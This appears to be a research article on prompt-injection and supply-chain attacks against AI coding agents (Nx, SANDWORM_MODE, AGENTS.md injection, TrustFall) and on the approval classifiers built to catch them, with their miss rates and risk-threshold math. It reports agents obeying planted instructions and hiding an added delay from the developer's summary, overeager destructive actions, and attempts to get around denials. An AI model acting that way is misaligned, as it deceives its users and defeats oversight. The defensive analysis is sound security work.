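The first well-known case involved Nx, a build tool with 4.6 million weekly downloads, according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. The attackers altered Nx's build workflow so that it sent them the project's npm token, then published malicious versions on 26 August. Kurmi (2025) found that these stayed online for just over five hours. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* describes how the malware prompted the victim's command-line agents, including Claude and Gemini, to list sensitive files. The malware then uploaded the stolen data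 to a public GitHub repository.

The Nx malware gave the agents a task directly, whereas a worm that appeared on npm in February 2026 tried to plant instructions they would keep following. Researchers call the worm SANDWORM_MODE, after a name in its code. SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM* reports 19 malicious packages, which relied on developers mistyping the names of popular ones.

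Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, analyzed the malware for Endor Labs. The malware collected npm and GitHub tokens, environment variables and cryptocurrency keys as soon as a program loaded the package. It also queried any password manager that the developer had left unlocked on the command line. It then waited 48 to 96 hours on a developer's machine, according to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026). On build servers, which may exist only briefly, the worm continued at once.

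In its later stage, the worm used the stolen tokens to infect the victim's own packages and repositories. It also saved an MCP server in a hidden folder and added it to the settings of any coding agents it found, including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. Every tool description on that server contained instructions for the model to pass SSH keys and other secrets to the tool, much as in Invariant Labs' attack on Cursor. Unlike in that attack, the developer didn't have to connect the malicious server, because the malware did.

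This part of the worm may never have worked as intended. Raj found that the MCP server saved the credentials in a folder on the victim's disk, but found no code that sent them anywhere. The feature could be unfinished, or the attackers could have planned to collect the files later. Raj's analysis doesn't show how often agents handed over credentials.

### Instructions left in a project file

A malicious package can also influence an agent without using an MCP server. Many projects contain an AGENTS.md file that describes the project's conventions to coding agents. Agents treat this file as trusted guidance, so anyone who can write to it can give them instructions.

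NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of this attack on OpenAI's Codex. NVIDIA's security researchers wrote a malicious library and used it in a small program that printed "Hello, World!". A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting. When Codex built the program, the library checked for an environment variable indicating that it was running inside Codex, so it would stay inactive on ordinary machines. It then wrote an AGENTS.md file.

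The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the developer's request and leave the delay out of its summary. Codex complied, and the pull request summary did not mention the delay. Codex also added a code comment asking other AI models not to mention it.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI replied in August that the attack did not significantly increase the risk a compromised dependency already poses, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA considers this fair, since the library could already run its own code.

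SANDWORM_MODE supports OpenAI's view when it comes to credential theft on a developer's machine. A package that runs with the user's permissions hardly needs an agent to find a key. The worm took most of its secrets by reading files and environment variables directly, and the part that relied on an agent may have yielded no secrets.

The argument is weaker when the agent can do something the package can't. In NVIDIA's test, Codex had no internet access, so the library could not send data out or download more code. Codex could still produce a pull request that a developer might merge into the product. The library could have edited the source file directly, and Codex might have included the change, but a prewritten edit suits few projects. An agent can adapt a harmful change to whatever code it finds, and it also writes the description that a reviewer reads first. NVIDIA told OpenAI something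 similar, citing adaptive attacks and the limits of manual review.

The test shows only part of this, because the program was a few lines long and Codex left the old greeting in place. A reviewer would have noticed the problem immediately. A subtle change in a large project would be harder to find.

OpenAI also assumed in its reply that the attacker had already compromised a dependency. Novee undermined that assumption a year later when it found that a writable AGENTS.md file could carry an attacker's instructions from one stage of an automated Codex workflow to the next. Underhill reports that OpenAI then separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input. OpenAI's reply is still valid for the attack NVIDIA submitted, but not for instruction files in general.

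### Servers that start before the model reads anything

A repository can contain a file that lists the project's MCP servers, so everyone on a team gets the same tools. The entry for a local server includes the command that starts it. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a study published on 7 May 2026, examined what happens when an attacker writes that file.

The researchers tested four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Each asks whether the user trusts a newly opened folder. If the user agrees, the agent can start the project's servers immediately, and a malicious repository can include settings that approve them in advance. A server is an ordinary program with the user's permissions, so it can read SSH keys, cloud credentials and other projects, and contact the internet. The attack works without a tool call or a mistake by the model.

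The attack can fit in two small configuration files, with the malicious code inside the start command. A scan for suspicious scripts would find none. All four agents were vulnerable, but their dialogs gave users different amounts of warning:

| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists them by name | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
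| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code gave a clearer warning. Its dialog said that the project's MCP file could run code and offered to open the folder with the MCP servers disabled. The newer dialog says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder, but doesn't suggest that a separate program will start with access to the rest of the machine.

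Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. In its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to all of the project's configuration, and the dialog marks the security boundary. In October 2025, it had fixed an earlier flaw that let servers start before the user answered the dialog. Adversa AI accepts this boundary but argues that users cannot give informed consent to something the dialog doesn't mention.

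Claude Code handles another setting more strictly, which strengthens that argument. If a repository tries to switch off permission prompts for Claude's built-in tools, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with refusal preselected. Starting an unknown program does not trigger this warning. Anthropic responded that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence.

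AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a similar flaw, which let the software behind Amazon Q automatically run commands from a project's configuration files. AWS was stricter, classing the flaw as a vulnerability even though it too required the user to trust the project first.

Anthropic's official GitHub integration runs Claude Code on build servers without a terminal, so the trust dialog never appears. The integration also enables the project's MCP servers automatically, so an attacker needs to add only one file, which they can do through a pull request. Adversa AI tested this on its own repository with a fake secret in the build server's environment. Seconds after the workflow started, the researchers' collection address received the secret and the server's other environment variables. In a real project, the damage would depend on which credentials the workflow makes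 available when it handles a stranger's pull request.

Companies can block the attack on developers' machines with centrally managed settings, which a repository cannot override. But in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa AI's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, said the firm had not often seen customers configure these settings securely. For build servers, Adversa AI recommends not running Claude Code on unreviewed pull requests, or at least requiring a person to approve any change to the MCP file.

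### What a check on tool calls can see

A check that examines each tool call before it runs would have had very different chances in these cases:

| Attack | Visible as a tool call | Outside the check's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cline's triage agent | The command to install a package | The install script, the altered cache and the theft by the nightly workflow |
| SANDWORM_MODE | The agent reading keys and passing them to the planted MCP server | The worm's own theft of credentials and its changes to the agent's settings |
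| NVIDIA's AGENTS.md test | The build command, then the edit that adds the delay | The library writing the instruction file |
| TrustFall | Nothing | The malicious server starting and everything it does afterwards |

With Cline, the check would have had one good opportunity to stop the attack, but the command was deceptive. GitHub lets people refer to a commit in a fork as though it belonged to the original repository, so the package address in the planted title appeared to point to Cline's own repository. A check that compared the address with a list of trusted sources could have approved it. A simpler rule against installing anything would have worked better, since an agent that sorts issues has no reason to do so. Khan recommended removing the agent's shell and editing tools, which would have stopped the attack without anyone having to judge the command.

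The planted MCP server in SANDWORM_MODE is the easiest to catch with such a check, because the private key appears in the arguments of a call. The delay in NVIDIA's test is harder to catch because coding agents are meant to edit source code, so the check would have to compare the edit with the developer's request.

The TrustFall attack involves no tool call for an approval classifier to judge, so even a perfect classifier would not stop it. The harness has to get the user's approval before it starts a server, or a sandbox has to limit what the server can reach.

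Security software that monitors the whole machine can detect more, but malware is hard to distinguish from normal development. CrowdStrike studied 14 behaviours of SANDWORM_MODE. Nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers. Build servers publish packages and push code all day, and coding agents routinely start programs and change settings, so the worm's activity looked much like theirs. Because of the long delay on developers' machines, records of the original installation might also have expired before the worm did anything conspicuous.

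The packages were much easier to recognise before anyone installed them. Raj reports that Endor Labs' scanner flagged them within two to five minutes of publication, mainly because each contained a large block of disguised code that the genuine package did not have.

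## March to August 2026: approval by tier replaces a prompt for every action

Until 2026, the main check on a coding agent's tool calls was its user. By default, Claude Code asked before it ran a command or changed a file. A person who read every request carefully could have refused some of the calls described above, such as a command to install a stranger's package. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many prompts stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

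A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of an agent's requests are harmless and an attentive reviewer would accept them too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Users have more reasons to reject a plan than a single command, so differences in attention explain only part of the gap.

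Many users had also switched off some or all of the prompts, so without an automatic check, their commands often ran with no check at all. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

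Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can rescue a long task that is going wrong, but it is less useful against credential theft, since a single call can send a key off the machine before anyone reacts.

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a system that sorts tool calls into tiers. Low-risk calls run without review, and a classifier decides whether to approve the others. Anthropic calls its system auto mode, and OpenAI calls its system for Codex Auto-review. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans.

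### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands.

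The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures also make it possible to work out how often both failed:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have caught only six more commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

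The study is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands in a stream of routine ones, but weaker evidence of how often they miss them at work. The testers may have been less careful because they had no codebase or passwords of their own at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The vendor tested each person only once, with an obviously dangerous command. Many attacks on coding agents use commands that look ordinary, and the study doesn't show how either reviewer handles those. The published comparison also omits how many harmless commands each side blocked, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

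Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had already flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks.

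Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to confirm every action, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

Claude Code first assigns each call to one of three tiers:

1. **Calls that cannot change anything.** Reading files, searching text and navigating code run without review. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter.
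2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run without review, because a developer can inspect and undo them through version control.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, calls to MCP servers, file operations outside the project and the starting of subagents (further agents that take on part of the task) go to the approval classifier.

When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

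The classifier, which originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass this stage and run immediately, without detailed reasoning. If the first answer is to block, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer decides whether to block the call.

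Both stages apply the same written policy, which describes the user's trusted environment and lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, along with a few exceptions. By default, the trusted environment includes only the code repository the user is working in. The blocked actions include sending internal data outside, running code copied from external repositories and searching credential stores for usable tokens. The exceptions include pushing to the session's own branch and installing packages that the project already lists as dependencies.

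The classifier also has to judge what the user authorised. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one internal incident, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, and it deleted branches on the shared server. Under the policy, such a vague request doesn't authorise an irreversible deletion.

### Why the classifier never reads tool results

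The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the tool results and everything the agent wrote about its own actions.

Removing tool results from its input is the classifier's main protection against indirect prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives the file, so the instruction cannot influence it. It does receive the agent's web request, and can block it because the user never asked for anything like it.

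The classifier's input also leaves out the agent's own text, because a hijacked or overeager agent might write that the user had already approved an action, and the classifier might treat that claim as true.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs for the classifier. When it also received the agent's text and the tool results, it performed worse on a set of real incidents. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent got the job's number from a database query or made it up.

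The agent still has to read tool results to do its work, so a separate detector scans them first. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the detector adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should keep to the user's request. Because the detector does not remove the content or end the task, a false alarm disrupts the work much less than it did with the detector tested in AgentDojo.

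Subagents need additional checks because a subagent receives its task from the main agent as though a user had typed it. The classifier reviews the task before the main agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's actual request. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case something it read hijacked it. At that point, the classifier can only attach a warning to the results.

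When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user. If no user is present, as on a build server, it ends the process. This limits how many attempts a hijacked agent gets in one session.

### How many dangerous calls get through

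Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of tool calls. The first was 10,000 real calls by its employees, used to measure how often the classifier blocks harmless work. The second was 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. The third was 1,000 artificial exfiltration attempts, many of them disguised. These included web requests containing sensitive data, pushes to untrusted repositories and credentials hidden in web addresses.

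| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Exfiltration attempts missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevented about 810 needless blocks in the first set, but it let through about 39 exfiltration attempts that the first stage had caught. The reason for accepting this is that needless blocks add up over a long session. If errors are independent, fifty calls checked by the first stage alone would have a 99% chance of at least one needless block, compared with about 18% for both stages. A needless block is less disruptive than it used to be, because the agent can usually try something else without waiting for the user.

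Anthropic describes the 17% as the honest number for its system. It is also the least certain, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

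The 5.7% matters more for credential theft. Anthropic has since changed auto mode so that the classifier may no longer approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The change should remove mistakes about whether the user consented, but the classifier still has to recognise the theft.

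Before a push or pull request, the harness now also looks up whether the target repository is public, private or trusted, and passes the result to the classifier. In the five-call session described earlier, the classifier needs this information to distinguish a normal push from one that publishes a password. Because the harness does the lookup, the classifier gets this context without reading text that an attacker may have written.

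Anthropic made these changes partly in response to tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a sample of those that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it, including on attacks it had withheld. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to the withheld attacks, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

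Auto mode can also stop leaks that involve no attacker. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

### Codex reviews only what crosses the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Codex instead requires review only for actions its sandbox does not permit. By default, Codex can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands in the sandbox, but it cannot use the network. When it needs more, such as access to a website or a folder outside the sandbox, it has to ask for approval. Auto-review sends that request to a second agent rather than the user.

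OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions because the main agent is trained to finish tasks and may try to get around a refusal (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

According to OpenAI's (2026) account of its own use of Codex, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions by itself, but high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user. A risky command may therefore run if the user explicitly asked for it. OpenAI's setup also has a list of permitted and forbidden web addresses, and an unfamiliar address needs approval.

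Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713.
- The reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of these cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

With manual approval, each of the 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Since the sandbox handled almost 93% of the actions, the reviewer could review each of the others more thoroughly. The reviewer originally ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, and it reasoned about every request, unlike the first stage of Anthropic's classifier.

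OpenAI tested the reviewer mainly on artificial cases and reported recall, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer denied. Recall was 99.3% for prompt injections that led to running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. It fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, part of the drop comes from how OpenAI labelled the cases.

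OpenAI's reviewer missed about one in ten overeager actions (90.3% recall). Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of its overeager cases and 5.7% of its exfiltration attempts. The two products can't be ranked from these figures, because each company built its own tests. Anthropic's overeager cases came from real incidents, while OpenAI's were artificial. But both companies found overeager actions harder to catch than data theft, probably because data theft seldom resembles what the user asked for.

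### What each design leaves unexamined

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer reads a shortened record of the session that includes relevant tool results. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it can therefore check where a file or job number came from. Reading tool results also exposes it to text that an attacker may have planted.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
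|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | File reads and searches, edits inside the project, calls that match a narrow user rule | Anything the sandbox or the user's rules allow |
| Goes to the reviewer | Shell commands, web requests, MCP calls, file operations outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and MCP calls that need approval |
| Hidden from the reviewer | Tool results and all of the agent's own text | The agent's private reasoning |
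| Stops after | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |

Neither design normally reviews edits to the project's source code, such as the delay Codex added in NVIDIA's test. Anthropic relies on a developer to notice a bad edit later, which is harder when the agent omits it from its summary, as Codex did.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of auto mode on ambiguous tasks, in which 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were file edits inside the project. The testers counted harmful edits as misses, although the classifier never received them.

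An agent can also read a secret without review. In Claude Code, it can open a password file inside the project with the ordinary file-reading tool. In Codex, it can read any file that the sandbox makes visible. OpenAI's policy forbids searching for credentials, but the reviewer can apply it only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary. Both designs therefore depend heavily on catching the secret when the agent tries to send it out.

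Auto mode and Codex differ more in how they handle MCP tools. Auto mode sends calls to outside tools to the classifier unless a user's rule allows them. Codex uses its own settings and the annotations that describe a tool's behavior to decide whether a call needs approval. The MCP server supplies those annotations, so the settings matter most when the server's author is unknown.

Neither reviewer can easily judge a package's code, and auto mode makes an exception for packages the project already lists. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions send the agent to a malicious package as part of routine setup. A list of known dependencies also offers limited protection, because attackers can alter a tool a project already uses, as they did with LiteLLM's scanner.

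### How often current models follow planted instructions

A planted instruction reaches an approval classifier only if the model obeys it first. Models have become much harder to mislead since the tests of 2024 and 2025, although published attack success rates depend on the kind of task and how many attempts an attacker gets.

Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would have been almost certain after 25. The lower observed rate suggests that attacks nearly always failed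 in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

Both companies now report results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security. It covers coding, the use of tools and the operation of a computer, and it measures how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
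| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), and the Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which quotes Anthropic's system card. Each company's newer models clearly improved on its older ones. Comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic are less certain because the two may have used different versions of the benchmark or different safeguards.

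OpenAI also tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so a user who chooses it to save money gives up most of that improvement. Because OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, they may do better in this test than against an unfamiliar attacker.

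Digital Applied (2026) quotes a rate of 0.41% for coding alone from the Claude Fable 5 system card, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacker in that test could adapt its text and had 200 attempts per scenario.

Both companies have since released newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again in September. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's November system card, reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Those tests measure whether a model oversteps its task, which is a related but different problem from injection.

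The rates don't measure the chance that a particular developer will lose a password, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out. But an attacker who plants text in a popular project gets a new attempt each time someone's agent reads it, so even a low rate per attempt can produce victims. Newly written attacks may also succeed more often than those in an established benchmark. PromptArmor, which sells security for AI systems, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider.

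Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test models and approval systems together. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using software versions from July 2026. The injections were meant to cause serious harm, such as data theft or fraud.

| Model | Without an approval classifier | With an approval classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
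| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The result for Claude is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode, because the models had already resisted nearly every attack and the classifier had almost nothing left to catch. Zero successes in 720 attempts also leaves some room for doubt, because the attempts repeated only 72 scenarios. Anthropic paid for the test, and Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools in place of each company's, which left out the safeguards built into those products. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem.

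The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative about approval. Turning on Auto-review and the sandbox it depends on reduced successful attacks by about 69%, well short of the 99.3% recall that OpenAI measured on its own artificial injections. Some harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer and others may have looked legitimate to it, but the published rates do not separate these cases.

OpenAI had acknowledged both possibilities in April. Trębacz and colleagues write that people and automated attackers had misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where its actions would not reach the reviewer. OpenAI was fixing the cases it had found, but did not expect this kind of reviewer ever to provide a firm guarantee.

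The agent's response to a denial matters too, because a hijacked or overeager agent may try again. OpenAI tested this by starting runs just after Auto-review had rejected an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

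## Why sensitive tools are blocked on weaker evidence

Claude Code and Codex both focus their checks on calls that can do serious harm. If a hijacked agent reads a password file, the password is still on the machine, but a single web request can send it to an attacker. A short calculation shows how much the blocking threshold should change with the possible damage.

### The threshold formula

Suppose a check estimates that a call has probability *p* of being hijacked, meaning that planted instructions led the model to make it. Let *C* be the loss from blocking a harmless call, which is mostly time, and *L* the loss from running a hijacked one. In this simple version, correct decisions cause no loss.

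- Allowing the call has an expected cost of *p* × *L*.
- Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Blocking has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. This is true when *p* is above a threshold of *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Only the ratio of *L* to *C* matters, so the examples below set *C* to 1. The table shows what happens to a call with an estimated risk of 5% in each of three tiers.

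| Tier | Loss if a hijacked call runs (*L*) | Blocking threshold | Call with *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.5 | Allowed |
| Medium | 9 | 0.1 | Allowed |
| Sensitive | 99 | 0.01 | Blocked |

The evidence against the call is equally weak in every row, and only the possible damage differs. The losses are illustrative, and 99 is modest: if a needless block wastes one minute of a developer's time, it represents damage equal to about an hour and forty minutes. A stolen publishing token used to infect other people's machines would do far more damage, so the blocking threshold in that case should be well below 1%.

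### Why the strict setting does not cover every call

Anthropic's error rates for auto mode show how many harmless calls a low threshold would block if it applied to every tool. The classifier's first stage can represent a strict setting. On its own, it blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 1.8% of exfiltration attempts. Both stages together can represent a lenient setting, which blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and missed 5.7% of exfiltration attempts.

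In a hypothetical set of one million agent calls, 100 are hijacked. This base rate of one in 10,000 is assumed, not measured. Only 2% of the calls use sensitive tools, and all 100 hijacked calls are among them.

| Setting | Harmless calls blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient for every call | About 4,000 | About 6 |
| Strict for every call | About 85,000 | About 2 |
| Strict for the sensitive 2%, lenient for the rest | About 5,600 | About 2 |

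Using the strict setting everywhere catches about 4 more attacks and adds about 81,000 false blocks. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 21,000 times as much harm as a false block. Limiting the strict setting to sensitive tools catches the same 4 attacks and adds about 1,600 false blocks, or roughly 400 for each attack.

The result depends on the assumptions. If half the attacks used other tools, the strict tier would catch only 2 more. Harmless calls to sensitive tools probably also trigger the classifier more often than average, since a legitimate upload looks more like theft than a test run does. But the tier contains only 19,900 harmless calls, so even if the strict setting blocked all of them, the total would be less than a quarter of 81,000.

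Concentrating attacks in one tier also changes how much evidence is needed to block a call. Across all million calls, a given call has a one in 10,000 chance of being hijacked before anyone examines it. To raise that chance above a threshold of 0.5, a warning sign would have to be about 10,000 times as common in hijacked calls as in harmless ones. In the sensitive tier, the starting chance is one in 200 and the threshold is 0.01, so a sign that is just over twice as common in hijacked calls is enough.

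If *L* is greater than 199, the threshold falls below one in 200. The formula then favours blocking every call in the tier unless there is evidence that the call is harmless, such as an explicit user request. This supports Anthropic's instruction that its classifier treat an action the agent chose by itself as unauthorised.

### Sorting tools into tiers

The formula's *L* is hard to estimate for each tool, so designers usually rely on properties they can observe. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, rate an action's risk by whether it is reversible, whether outsiders can see its effects and whether it transfers anything of value. They rate reading and searching as low risk, moving a file as medium, and sending email, deleting records and transferring money as high.

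Two people labelled the tools independently and resolved disagreements by choosing the higher tier. Iyer and Suresh Babu reason that a label that is too high only adds an authorisation step, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool. This works well for tools that agents seldom use, but the added steps could become burdensome for a tool they call constantly, as the million-call example shows.

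Their system also hides medium- and high-risk tools from the model until a trusted source confirms a detail such as the recipient of an email. In their tests, this stopped injected calls to the hidden high-risk tools. The protection failed when attackers could use planted text to forge the confirmation.

A coding agent's shell can list a folder or upload it, so its tier has to depend on the arguments as well as the tool's name. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for Claude Code, Codex and two other agents. The monitor sorts tools into four classes (read-only, limited-write, system-interaction and high-danger), then classifies shell commands again by their content.

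ClawSentry also translates each call into an effect and a target, so it treats deleting a key file the same way whether the agent uses a shell command, a helper script or a built-in tool. If the monitor cannot determine what a script does, it sends the call to a model for review instead of blocking it immediately.

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) assign each tool call a risk tier based partly on keywords. Words such as "read" and "search" in a tool's name suggest low risk, while "send", "shell" and "credential" suggest danger. One dangerous word makes a call high risk, and adding an outside address or personal data makes it critical. The rules then multiply a base number of points for the tier by factors for the type of operation and for an outside recipient. A simple read uses about 0.4 points. A critical, irreversible action with an outside recipient uses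 at least 47, more than double the budget of 20 for the whole session. A language model's assessment then adjusts these points.

An attacker can avoid the listed words, as with keyword scans of tool descriptions, for example by naming a malicious MCP server's upload tool "fetch". The language model might detect the deception, but keyword matching alone would put the tool in the lowest tier.

### Adding, multiplying and taking the maximum

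A designer can either lower the threshold for a sensitive tool or keep the threshold and raise the tool's score. The two approaches can block the same calls, depending on how the tier changes the score. In the table, *s* is the score from other evidence and the general threshold is 0.10.

| How the tier changes the score | Example | Which calls the check blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed amount | *s* + 0.09 | Those with *s* above 0.01 |
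| Multiplies the score | *s* × 10 | Those with *s* above 0.01 |
| Sets a minimum below the threshold | The larger of *s* and 0.09 | Those with *s* above 0.10, as before |
| Sets a minimum above the threshold | The larger of *s* and 0.11 | All of them |

Adding 0.09 to the score or multiplying it by 10 has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01. Taking the maximum of the score and a fixed value blocks every call to the tool if that value is above the threshold, and has no effect on what the check blocks if it is below.

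ClawSentry combines these methods. It rates the danger of the tool, its target and the command, and keeps only the highest of the three, because they often describe the same risk. It then adds points for a risky session or an untrusted agent, and multiplies the total by up to 1.7 if the text contains signs of injection. Under its high-security settings, each point of danger is worth 0.40, and the medium, high and critical levels begin at 0.50, 1.20 and 1.80. With no other risks present, the scores are:

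| Highest danger rating | No signs of injection | Strongest signs of injection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 (low) | 0.68 (medium) |
| 2 | 0.80 (medium) | 1.36 (high) |
| 3 | 1.20 (borderline high) | 2.04 (critical) |

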